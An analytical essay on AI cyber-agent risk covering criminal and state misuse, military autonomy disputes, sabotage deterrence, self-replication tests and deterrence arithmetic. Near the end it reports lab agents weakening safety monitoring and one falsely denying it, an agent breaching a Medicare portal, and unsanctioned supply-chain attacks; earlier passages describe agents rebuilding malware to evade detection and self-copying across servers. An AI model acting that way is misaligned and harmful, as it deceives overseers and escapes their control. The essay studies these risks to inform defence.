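The most unusual part of the operation was how agents maintained the group's malware. They checked whether security products had begun to detect it and, when one did, changed and rebuilt it until it went undetected again. The human operators mainly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions. As in most of the criminal cases, though, people still chose the targets.

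Faster rebuilding weakens a defence that used to cost attackers a lot of time. Suppose a tool works for 10 days before defenders detect it, and people then need 20 days to replace it. The attackers have a working tool a third of the time:

share of time with a working tool = days until detection ÷ (days until detection + days to rebuild)

| Invented case | Rebuilding takes 20 days | Rebuilding takes 1 day |
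|---|---|---|
| Defenders detect the tool after 10 days | 33% | 91% |
| Defenders detect the tool after 5 days | 20% | 83% |

If defenders detect the tool twice as fast, attackers lose two fifths of their working time when people rebuild it, but less than a tenth when agents do. Anthropic says only that attackers can outpace defenders "at least in theory". Defences that don't depend on recognising particular malware, such as limiting what a stolen account can reach, keep more of their value.

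Both operations ran on Claude, so an American company could watch them and cut them off. It's odd that spies would accept this, especially Chinese ones, whose country makes good models of its own. They may have thought Claude was better enough to be worth the risk, or that nobody would notice. Spies and criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers won't appear in Anthropic's reports.

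### Would states build cyberweapons they can't control?

In both cases, people could have stopped the agents whenever they liked. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will eventually go further and build agents that plan and carry out whole cyber operations alone. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one. Their argument has four steps:

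- AI tools can already do nearly every part of a cyberattack, so what remains is mostly the work of joining them together.
- States have strong reasons to build such agents and to aim them at electricity, fuel and water.
- An arms race will push states to deploy them before testing them properly.
- An agent that copies itself across many networks may be impossible to remove completely.

The claim about technical feasibility has held up well. The Chinese campaign came close to joining the parts, though people still had to approve steps and check results. Dubber and Lazar concede that deciding what to do once inside a network is the weakest part. Reliability is also harder to achieve over a whole operation than over one stage. They use the standard model of a cyberattack, which has seven stages. An agent that gets each stage right 90% of the time completes all seven only 48% of the time, rising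 to 93% if it gets each stage right 99% of the time. An agent that can detect a failure and retry will do better, and today's models can work on much longer tasks than 2025 models could.

The argument about motives is more mixed. Dubber and Lazar think that threatening a rival's infrastructure gives a state leverage, and that a small country could use an agent as a "dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. The comparison is with nuclear weapons, but unlike a nuclear missile, a cyberweapon often depends on a secret weakness that the enemy can fix after learning about it. Dubber and Lazar make this point themselves when they discuss arms control. To deter anyone, a state has to reveal that its dead hand exists without revealing how it works, and it can't be sure that the weapon will still work years later.

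States might plausibly rush. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that officials in a race might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control if they thought falling behind was worse. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. But a weapon that might hit its owner's power grid is unattractive even to a reckless government. Nuclear-armed states have publicly said that they want to keep AI out of launch decisions, which suggests that leaders don't hand over authority lightly when the stakes are obvious.

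The last step, about an agent that nobody can remove, separates these weapons from an autonomous tank. A tank runs out of fuel and ammunition, while software can keep copying itself. Malware has escaped its makers' control before. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and Britain attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Dubber and Lazar put the damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, another worm from that year, at more than $14 billion, although neither could adapt to the systems it encountered.

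But those worms were only a few hundred kilobytes each. Kimi K3.1 Pro is millions of times as large, and few infected office computers could run it. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have copied hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies without anyone noticing in time. They add that an agent could put its full model only on powerful machines and leave small programs elsewhere. One model could also be split among many computers, they write, though slow connections would hurt its performance. They expect engineers to solve this within a few years. Until then, a smaller model seems more likely to be used, which would be easier to spread but less capable.

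Even an agent that spread widely might not cause a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar use a definition of catastrophe that puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed about 230,000 people, at the low end. No cyberattack has come close to that scale. A long failure of electricity and water across a large country might, so their advice to keep manual controls and paper backups is sensible even if their prediction is wrong. These would also help after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm.

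### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best public evidence of what a powerful military wants from AI comes from a contract dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War. Anthropic had put Claude on classified American networks, where staff used it for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. The department insisted on terms that allowed any lawful use.

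The dates up to March come from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| February 26 | Anthropic refused, a day before Hegseth's deadline |
| March 3 | Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk |
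| March 6 | The department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| August | A federal judge in California ruled against the government over a parallel designation |
| September 25 | An appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case |

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because today's AI isn't reliable enough for them, though they may prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making AI more reliable, but the department hadn't accepted. He objected to mass surveillance on principle, arguing that some of it is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI, so a promise to obey the law wouldn't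 prevent it.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called the request simple common sense and said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions, according to Common Dreams. The concern is fair, because a commander who relies on a tool in battle needs to know that its supplier won't switch it off. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a part in operational decisions and that its two exceptions covered broad areas of use.

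Judges have disagreed about the case. The California judge called the department's action unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). In Washington, the appeals court majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable for military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said the law doesn't cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

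President Trump also changed the rules for other suppliers on June 5, when he signed a memorandum that requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). Suppliers also need government approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that the military depends on.

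But the same memorandum also aims for robust, steerable and controllable systems with clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). According to Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders remain personally accountable, and the Pentagon had 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, which must respect the chain of command.

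The American military is therefore removing its suppliers' limits while saying that it will keep its own. An agent under these rules refuses fewer requests and its supplier can't shut it down, but it is still supposed to remain under military command. Its safety depends on the military's own controls. If a supplier such as Anthropic discovered that its model had begun to misread targets, it would need an official's permission to change the model. That delay could be fatal unless soldiers could stop the system themselves.

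The dispute also shows that one cautious lab can achieve little by refusing. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Constantin. Anthropic's refusal led the department to switch suppliers and perhaps delayed it by some months. The switch does not show that the department has used the replacements for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and other suppliers may have limits that they discuss less publicly.

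The Pentagon is interested in autonomous weapons as well as chatbots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The command's name doesn't show how much its weapons will do unsupervised. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. An assessor should ask who approves each target, how long a weapon can act without contact, and whether anyone has tested the means of recalling it.

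### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A rival government might be able to stop a government that is determined to build something, even though laws and contracts can't. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and applies mainly to states that can train frontier models.

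A country that tries to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate others endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the AI. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. A government that expects sabotage has little reason to spend a fortune on the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think that this threat of sabotage already exists and could delay superintelligence without a treaty.

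The sabotage could become more severe in stages:

1. Spying on the project and its staff
2. Covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run so that the model turns out badly
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. Physical attacks on those buildings
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking because the victim would destroy them in return. MAIM relies mostly on deterrence by denial, in which a government holds back because it expects its project to be sabotaged before it brings any benefit. This works only if sabotage is very likely to succeed. For example, if a project costs $100 billion and would bring benefits worth $500 billion (both numbers are invented), a government will go ahead unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 80%.

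Sabotage happens only if a rival notices the project, recognises it as dangerous, is willing to act, and succeeds. If each of these has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of sabotage is only 66%, which is too low to stop the project from going ahead. At 95% each, the chance is 81%, which is barely enough to stop it. MAIM can therefore fail even if every part usually works, and there are serious objections to each part.

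A government might try to hide the project, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a large data centre is hard to conceal, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Insiders could still leak or sabotage it. Their argument is convincing for the biggest training runs, which use hundreds of thousands of chips. It is less convincing for a new idea that makes training much cheaper, because satellite photographs would not reveal the idea and spies might miss it.

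Even a visible project may not cross an obvious line. The same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about AI that does all the research needed to build its successors, but AI already does part of this work at the leading labs, and its share can rise gradually. They propose that rivals inspect each other's data centres, so that nobody attacks one that only runs ordinary services. They also suggest that AI inspectors could check the code and report a verdict without revealing secrets. They call this idea speculative, and each side would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector. Rivals would still have to agree on a threshold before anyone could inspect for it.

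Sabotage could also start a war. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the stages of escalation clear in advance, develop better cyberattacks so they don't need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. They expect physical attacks to be unnecessary. These measures would save lives if an attack happened, but a government might still hesitate to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival's most valuable project. If that rival knows the government will hesitate, the threat is a much weaker deterrent.

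Secret sabotage can delay a project, but it also has to be at least suspected by the victim to work as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives a saboteur cover. But a government that blames a failed run on bad luck will fix what it thinks went wrong and try again.

Finally, a project could spread its computing across many sites. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most AI computing power is still in large data centres, and that tracking chips would keep it visible. Their AI inspections are partly meant for a future in which AI development needs fewer chips or is less centralised. Their answer is reasonable for now, because spreading a huge training run over dozens of sites is slow and awkward. It would stop being reasonable if agents learned to improve themselves with little computing power, a possibility that Clymer and colleagues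 consider speculative.

MAIM is therefore most believable for a few enormous projects that everyone can see. It has almost no bearing on the agents in the Chinese and Russian cases, because no country is likely to bomb a data centre to stop email theft.

### Which states can other countries deter?

States have more to lose than any other builder, including trade, territory and alliances. They can also negotiate with each other, which a government can't do with an anonymous hobbyist. But they can hide programmes, protect the people who run them and convince themselves that a rival is ahead.

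A government's belief about whether its rival has such a weapon can matter more than whether the rival actually has one. Suppose a government gains 20 points from building an autonomous cyberweapon if its rival has one too, and loses 10 points, through the risk of accidents, if the rival has none. It will build the weapon if it thinks the chance that its rival has one is above a third. If its estimate is 50%, an inspection that lowered it to 20% would stop the government from building, even though neither country's power had changed. Political signals can raise the estimate. Researchers at China's Fudan University interpreted the dispute with Anthropic as showing that Washington won't let AI companies keep their own limits in national security contracts. A Chinese official who reads this may conclude that American agents will soon have fewer limits, and question whether China's should have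 more.

Cyberweapons are especially hard to inspect. Dubber and Lazar argue that a ban wouldn't work because such weapons are cheap and deniable, and because a state that reveals its methods makes them useless. They would rather improve defences and try to stop the weapons spreading. Their objection is strong against a ban on possession but weaker against limited promises about conduct, such as leaving hospitals and water systems alone, because victims can at least see when somebody breaks such a promise, even if they can't always prove who did. States may also accept limits they already want for themselves, such as human control over nuclear launches.

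| Type of state | What it could lose | What weakens deterrence | What is most likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has companies that train frontier models | Trade, chips, data centres and, in the worst case, a war | Secrecy, and fear that a rival is ahead | Direct talks, inspections of the largest projects, and tested means of shutdown |
| Adapts open-weight models | Access to foreign chips, cloud services and markets | Downloaded models that nobody can withdraw | Sanctions while it still has trade to lose, and better defences |
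| Relies on proxies | Little, unless somebody proves the connection | Plausible denial | Tracing payments and orders, and holding the sponsor responsible |

Sanctions work poorly against a country already under them. North Korea has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, and has little foreign trade left to threaten. It behaves much like a criminal group, though it also has an army. Other countries still have some influence because North Korea needs money, and they can freeze stolen funds and make thefts harder.

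Spying is also hard to deter, but for a different reason. Most governments do it, so they rarely punish each other severely for it, and an officer who stays in Moscow or Beijing is unlikely to be arrested. Deterrence by denial is more useful here. When an AI company closes a spy's account, it stops that operation, at least until the spy finds another model, even though the spy's government isn't punished.

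Proxies let a government avoid much of the blame, but they are hard to control, which is also why states are wary of autonomous agents. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's security service with using criminal hackers to break into Yahoo accounts. The prosecutors said one of the hackers also used his access to enrich himself. Canadian police arrested another hacker, who went to prison in the United States, but American authorities could not arrest the officers.

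A proxy with an autonomous agent would be even harder to supervise, since the sponsor would have to trust both the proxy and the software. Dubber and Lazar urge governments never to give such weapons to proxies, who may lack the discipline to prevent accidents. A copied agent also can't be taken back. After a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from America's National Security Agency, other states and criminals used them, and one of the tools helped WannaCry spread. A government therefore has a selfish reason not to arm a proxy, because the proxy, or anyone who steals the agent from it, could later use the agent against the government's own hospitals.

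## Which builders matter at each level of capability

How much harm any of these groups could do depends on what its agents can do. A careless hobbyist whose agent knows only old, familiar tricks is mostly a nuisance, but the same hobbyist could do lasting damage with an agent that nobody can remove. The groups therefore need separate rankings for four levels of ability:

- Known weaknesses: the agent exploits security flaws that defenders already know about and could fix.
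- Defended networks: the agent breaks into a network that follows good security practice, with no human help.
- Survival: the agent keeps running and makes copies of itself while people try to remove it.
- Successor: the agent does AI research well enough to produce an agent stronger than itself.

An agent doesn't have to reach these levels in order. For example, it might survive for months by moving between neglected servers without getting into a well-defended network.

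### How near each level is

Agents can already exploit known weaknesses, and running one takes very little skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* discusses hacking puzzles that people, including some with a background in cybersecurity, found very difficult in 2025, even with eight hours and a chatbot. Today someone with no such background can solve all the puzzles by installing a coding agent. RAND adds that such puzzles measure only attack, and that AI may be helping defenders too.

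The best evidence on defended networks comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test AI attackers. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, it has no weak route planted by the designers, and its security is stronger (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). AISI spent five months building it with a security firm and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models.

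| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulations. Earlier in 2026, AISI had found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview got through a small, undefended network in six of ten attempts.

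The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, that the network was smaller than most companies' and that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no passwords. The result is therefore better evidence about moving through a network than about getting in from outside. Twelve successes in a row also don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20.

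Agents look less capable in tests on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "elite" ones. Agents can now compromise a carefully built network that nobody is watching, but it is not yet known whether they can compromise one with alert defenders.

Researchers have shown that AI agents can copy models onto other machines, but have not shown that the copies can survive there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents break into practice servers and install working copies of an open-weight model. The best open-weight model succeeded in 33% of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for a Claude model released nine months earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 was copying another developer's model,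 however, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private. In one run, an agent passed copies along a chain of three more machines in under three hours with no human help.

These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. One open-weight model refused in 77 of 124 runs, but refusals would not slow down a builder who had removed them. However, every server had a flaw that was easy to exploit, suitable chips and no further defences, and nobody tried to remove the copies. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how to detect AI outside human control, that current systems have not fully demonstrated an escape of this kind. They knew of no confirmed real case.

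No public evidence shows an agent producing a stronger successor on its own. The closest evidence is about how much AI speeds up human researchers. METR spent 11 weeks examining this at Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a general benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% CI: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers.

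METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On that estimate, if progress is twice as fast with AI, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

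Anthropic still has human researchers and a vast supply of chips, so an outsider who stole its best model would not get the same research speed-up. This level is the furthest away of the four, but it could arrive with the least warning because faster research shortens the wait for the next improvement.

### Ranking the five groups

The table ranks the groups within each column by how likely they are to use an unrestricted agent harmfully at that level, with 1 as the most likely. The ranking covers roughly the next year and combines each group's capability, its motive and how easily it could be deterred. The group ranked 1 for survival is the most likely to attempt such an agent, but the agent itself may still be unlikely.

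| Group | Known weaknesses | Defended networks | Survival | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 3: thousands could do it, but few want to hurt anyone | 3: most must wait for open-weight models | 4: some are curious enough, but few have the hardware | 5: they can't pay for the research or the training |
| Startups | 4: victims can find and sue them | 4: the owners of networks pay them to test, with permission | 5: an agent that keeps its own money earns them nothing | 2: a rich one could try, though investors and chip suppliers could stop it |
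| Accelerationists | 5: hacking serves few of their aims | 5: the same reason applies | 1: a few say they want agents that nobody can stop | 3: a few hold influential jobs or have access to a lab's models |
| Criminals | 1: they already do it for money | 2: stolen keys give them strong models, and large victims pay well | 3: a persistent agent could keep stealing, but might not hand over the money | 4: stealing or downloading a model is cheaper |
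| States | 2: spies use known flaws too, but choose fewer victims | 1: they have skilled staff, strong models and little fear of arrest | 2: it would help inside an enemy's network, but could spread home | 1: the United States and China have the chips and fear falling behind |

The ranking in the survival column is the least certain. Accelerationists come first there largely because of one writer's account of private conversations, and one documented launch by a state or criminal group would change the order. Criminals' first place in the known weaknesses column is much more certain, because their attacks are already happening.

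### Who arrives first and who arrives later

A group can be dangerous because it reaches a level of capability early or because it has many members at that level. The leading labs reach each level first because they train the models. Their governments can often get access soon afterwards. Criminals with stolen API keys may get access soon after that, though they still have to get past a closed model's refusals. According to Thesis9, OpenAI has a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer hacking requests, but it offers that version only to approved security users and monitors how they use it.

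Most other builders have to wait for an equally capable open-weight model, which in cybersecurity has recently taken six or seven months. AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so with the same lag, an open-weight model of equal ability would arrive in about April 2027. That date is uncertain, because when AISI measured the lag earlier in 2026, it warned that it could not predict whether open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

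Few builders can make these agents at first, and most of them have a lot to lose. They include states, which rival governments can threaten, and companies, which courts can fine. When model weights become public, thousands of people gain the ability at the same time, and no one knows who they all are.

### The chance that at least one builder acts

A small chance per person can become a large one across a crowd. If each builder has a chance *p* of launching a dangerous agent, each holds back with a chance of 1 − *p*. If *n* builders decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

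1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The numbers below are invented. The last column shows what happens if better deterrence halves each builder's chance of acting.

| Builders | Chance that each acts | Chance that at least one acts | The same, if each chance halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 governments | 20% | 67% | 41% |
| 100 specialists | 0.1% | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 hobbyists | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Halving each builder's chance of launching an agent makes it much less likely that anyone will launch one if the builders are five governments, but hardly less likely if they are 10,000 hobbyists. To bring the chance that at least one hobbyist does so down to 10%, deterrence would have to cut each person's chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 95,000, which no law is likely to do. With this many people, it is more useful to limit what each launch can do, or to delay when 10,000 people have the means.

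These numbers have to be invented because nobody has counted the people who could build such an agent, and there have been too few serious launches to estimate how many of them would do it. The formula also treats everyone as equally likely to launch one, when a few people probably account for most of the danger. And it counts all launches, many of which would fail.

The assumption of independence matters even more. For example, there might be only a 10% chance that the available open-weight model is good enough for a dangerous launch. If it is, each of the 10,000 hobbyists has a 1% chance of launching an agent, and if it isn't, nobody can. The average chance per person is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one launch is about 10%, instead of over 99.9% if the hobbyists were independent. A shared obstacle can therefore reduce the risk much more than the simple formula implies. Among governments,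 a connection can instead raise the risk, because a government that sees its rival build a weapon becomes more likely to build its own.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning people can cause a launch by mistake, even if none of them is as extreme as Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Bostrom and two other philosophers, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, called this the unilateralist's curse. It applies when any one member can act alone and the others can't undo the action. Whether the group acts then depends on its most optimistic member, who is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

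For example, suppose that releasing an agent would do 10 points of harm overall. Each builder estimates the effect honestly and independently, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single builder has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that the release would do good. The chance that at least one builder makes this mistake rises to 58% with five builders and 97% with 20, even though no builder is more reckless than before.

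A builder who understands this has a reason to hold back when several equally informed people have decided against the same release. Comparing estimates before launch and publishing accounts of past failures both help optimists find their mistakes. These approaches could work well among companies and sincere believers in open release, but they do nothing about criminals, who launch agents for reasons other than a mistaken belief that doing so is good for everyone.

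### Can one careful leader protect everyone?

If there are so many later builders, the first builder's restraint may not achieve much. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, considers a future in which very many people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work as well as a human expert, before anyone can build safe AGI. She notes that small teams have often reproduced the leaders' results with far fewer resources, that large organisations would struggle to keep software secret from a determined thief, and that companies that stop publishing find it harder to recruit. She also considers a case where someone builds safe AGI first but can't use it to protect people from the unsafe AGI that follows.

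*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) concentrates on that second case and is pessimistic. Attacking may be easier than defending. People may not trust a well-behaved AGI enough to give it the authority and resources it needs, and a responsible owner may refuse to use it aggressively. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI.

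A related argument is that if rivals are between three months and two years behind, the leader has only that long to make its own AGI reliable enough to stop them. If it fails, each rival in turn has to show the same restraint, including any foreign spy agency that has stolen the code. On this view, a careful leader gains only a short delay unless somebody uses that time to solve the technical problem.

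These arguments depend on one uncontrolled system being able to overwhelm all the others. An agent that can improve itself rapidly may be able to do that, but an agent that steals hotel bookings can't, however many people have one. For the agents that exist now, a delay of a few months is clearly valuable because defenders can fix things in the meantime. Later events support Bergal's worry about secrecy, since Chinese labs have collected Claude's answers on a huge scale and criminals have tried to get access to unreleased models.

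AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) argues that openly releasing AGI would put criminals and rogue states on an equal footing with governments. Users would soon remove its safeguards, as they did with Meta's Llama 2 for about $200. AGI would also help defenders, but the United States and its allies would gain less from it because they already have excellent scientists.

Groups with the same model can run very different numbers of copies, so "equal footing" goes too far. By the earlier estimate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a criminal group that rents 16 chips could run 20 agents, while a government with 290,000 chips could run more than 360,000. The essay is more convincing about tasks for which 20 expert-level agents working nonstop are enough.

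### Does scarce computing power leave only states and large firms?

This difference in numbers supports a more reassuring view, that individuals and small groups will never matter much because computing power will stay scarce. The argument is strongest for AI research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) explains why having many chips helps when a computer can check an answer with little computation. Agents can then make an enormous number of attempts, each with a tiny chance of success, and keep the one that works.

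If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the at-least-one formula gives a group that makes 100 attempts a day a 1% chance of a breakthrough that day. A government that makes 100,000 attempts a day is almost certain to get one. So a hobbyist with a good idea might get lucky, but steady progress toward a successor needs thousands of chips.

Some builders are also easier to watch because only a few cloud companies run frontier models. Bollinger and colleagues call these companies a "chokepoint", since an agent built on such a model has to contact one of them at every step of its reasoning. An agent that runs on its owner's hardware avoids this contact, so Bollinger and colleagues expect detection to get harder as more agents run locally.

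For break-ins, though, computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy at a median cost of $168, and an equally good open-weight model would probably cost about the same to run. The scarce-computing view is therefore about right for building a successor but wrong for attacks on ordinary companies. Survival is in between, because each copy needs a suitable chip, but an agent might hijack one.

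Generous and colleagues, two of whom work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, wrote in November 2025 that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups threaten the survival of a society. They warned that this might be true only of the technology at the time. They also hadn't found a satisfactory response to such a threat, because safeguards on models are easy to break and no country can control what others release.

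### What defenders can do with a few months

A lag protects people only if someone uses it to improve defences. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test version of its research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. The British government has run a similar trial, which the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes as part of a plan to use frontier AI to protect public services.

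How much a few months' lag helps depends on how fast an organisation can make repairs. Imagine a hospital group with 400 weaknesses that a new model could find, and a team that can fix 20 a week. With a six-month lag, the team fixes them all with about six weeks to spare. With a three-month lag, it fixes 260 and leaves 140 open to attackers. A hospital that needs nine months to approve a new security tool benefits from neither lag.

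Some of the defensive work doesn't require AI. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports advice from an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to expose fewer systems to the internet, deal with old software, and set stricter limits on who can log in to what. An account that can open only one database is less useful to an attacker, even if the attacker found it by a completely new method. After the Zero Energy result, the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which says AI progress changes the risk for all organisations.

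Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a broader case for preparation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want institutions to reform. A resilient society can withstand a shock and recover, for example because a water company has practised running its pumps by hand.

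Resilience has a big advantage when there are many builders, because it works without anyone knowing who they are. A tested backup is as useful against a teenager as against a foreign army. Resilience also answers part of Byrnes's argument, since people don't have to prevent every attack if most attacks do limited damage. But slow institutions can give attackers an advantage. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a city council may spend a year choosing a supplier. Resilience also offers little protection against an agent that could produce ever stronger successors.

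### Are the cautious labs the main danger?

All this attention to outsiders may be misplaced. The leading labs reach every level first, run more agents than anyone else, and use models internally that they haven't released. They also had plenty of trouble in 2026:

- By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.
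- In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government didn't learn of it until September.
- OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it.
- Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It then suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

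Public testers have found related problems. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. Careful evaluators can have these problems too, and AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its own cyber tests.

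The labs also give somewhat less attention than before to agents that copy themselves. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed this ability as a reason for stronger safeguards, but the latest version does not. OpenAI now treats it as a subject for research and no longer as a reason to delay a release.

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare labs with other builders, because labs look for misbehaviour and publish some of what they find, while a criminal whose agent attacks the wrong company has no reason to tell anyone. The labs could also shut down the agents in the incidents they reported, and the damage was mostly small. Criminals are still clearly more harmful when attacks exploit known weaknesses.

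The objection is right about a successor. A lab that automates its own research would have the model, chips and staff in one place, and could accidentally lose control of the system it builds. If the table had a row for the cautious labs, they would rank first in the successor column, above every state.

### Why deterrence stops helping after launch

The break-even condition applies to a builder who is still deciding whether to launch. Once an agent can run without its builder, the threat of punishing the builder no longer affects what the agent does. Arresting the builder can stop an ordinary agent, because its bills go unpaid or the police take the computer, but an agent that pays its own bills and has copies elsewhere keeps running.

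The agent itself has no career or freedom to lose. Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI would have different motives from a person and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Threatening to shut down an agent that tries to preserve itself might influence it, but might equally teach it to hide. Punishing one builder can still discourage others, though a builder who wants to be remembered for an unstoppable agent may see a trial as publicity.

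The defenders' remaining option is removal, and by the at-least-one formula, the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one survives. If defenders have a 95% chance of finding and disabling each of 50 copies, the chance that at least one survives is 92%. To reduce that to 5%, they would need a 99.9% chance of removing each copy.

Defenders may not have to find every copy if they can stop the survivors from spreading. A copy that succeeds in 33% of its attempts to replicate, and gets ten attempts before defenders remove it, leaves 3.3 new copies on average. If defenders fix the easiest flaws and the success rate drops to 6%, each copy leaves 0.6 on average. A population of 100 copies would then shrink to 60, 36 and so on, and would probably be gone after ten rounds. Both percentages come from tests on easy targets, so real rates could be much lower. But a copy that stays quiet for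 a year could start spreading again when someone discovers a new flaw.

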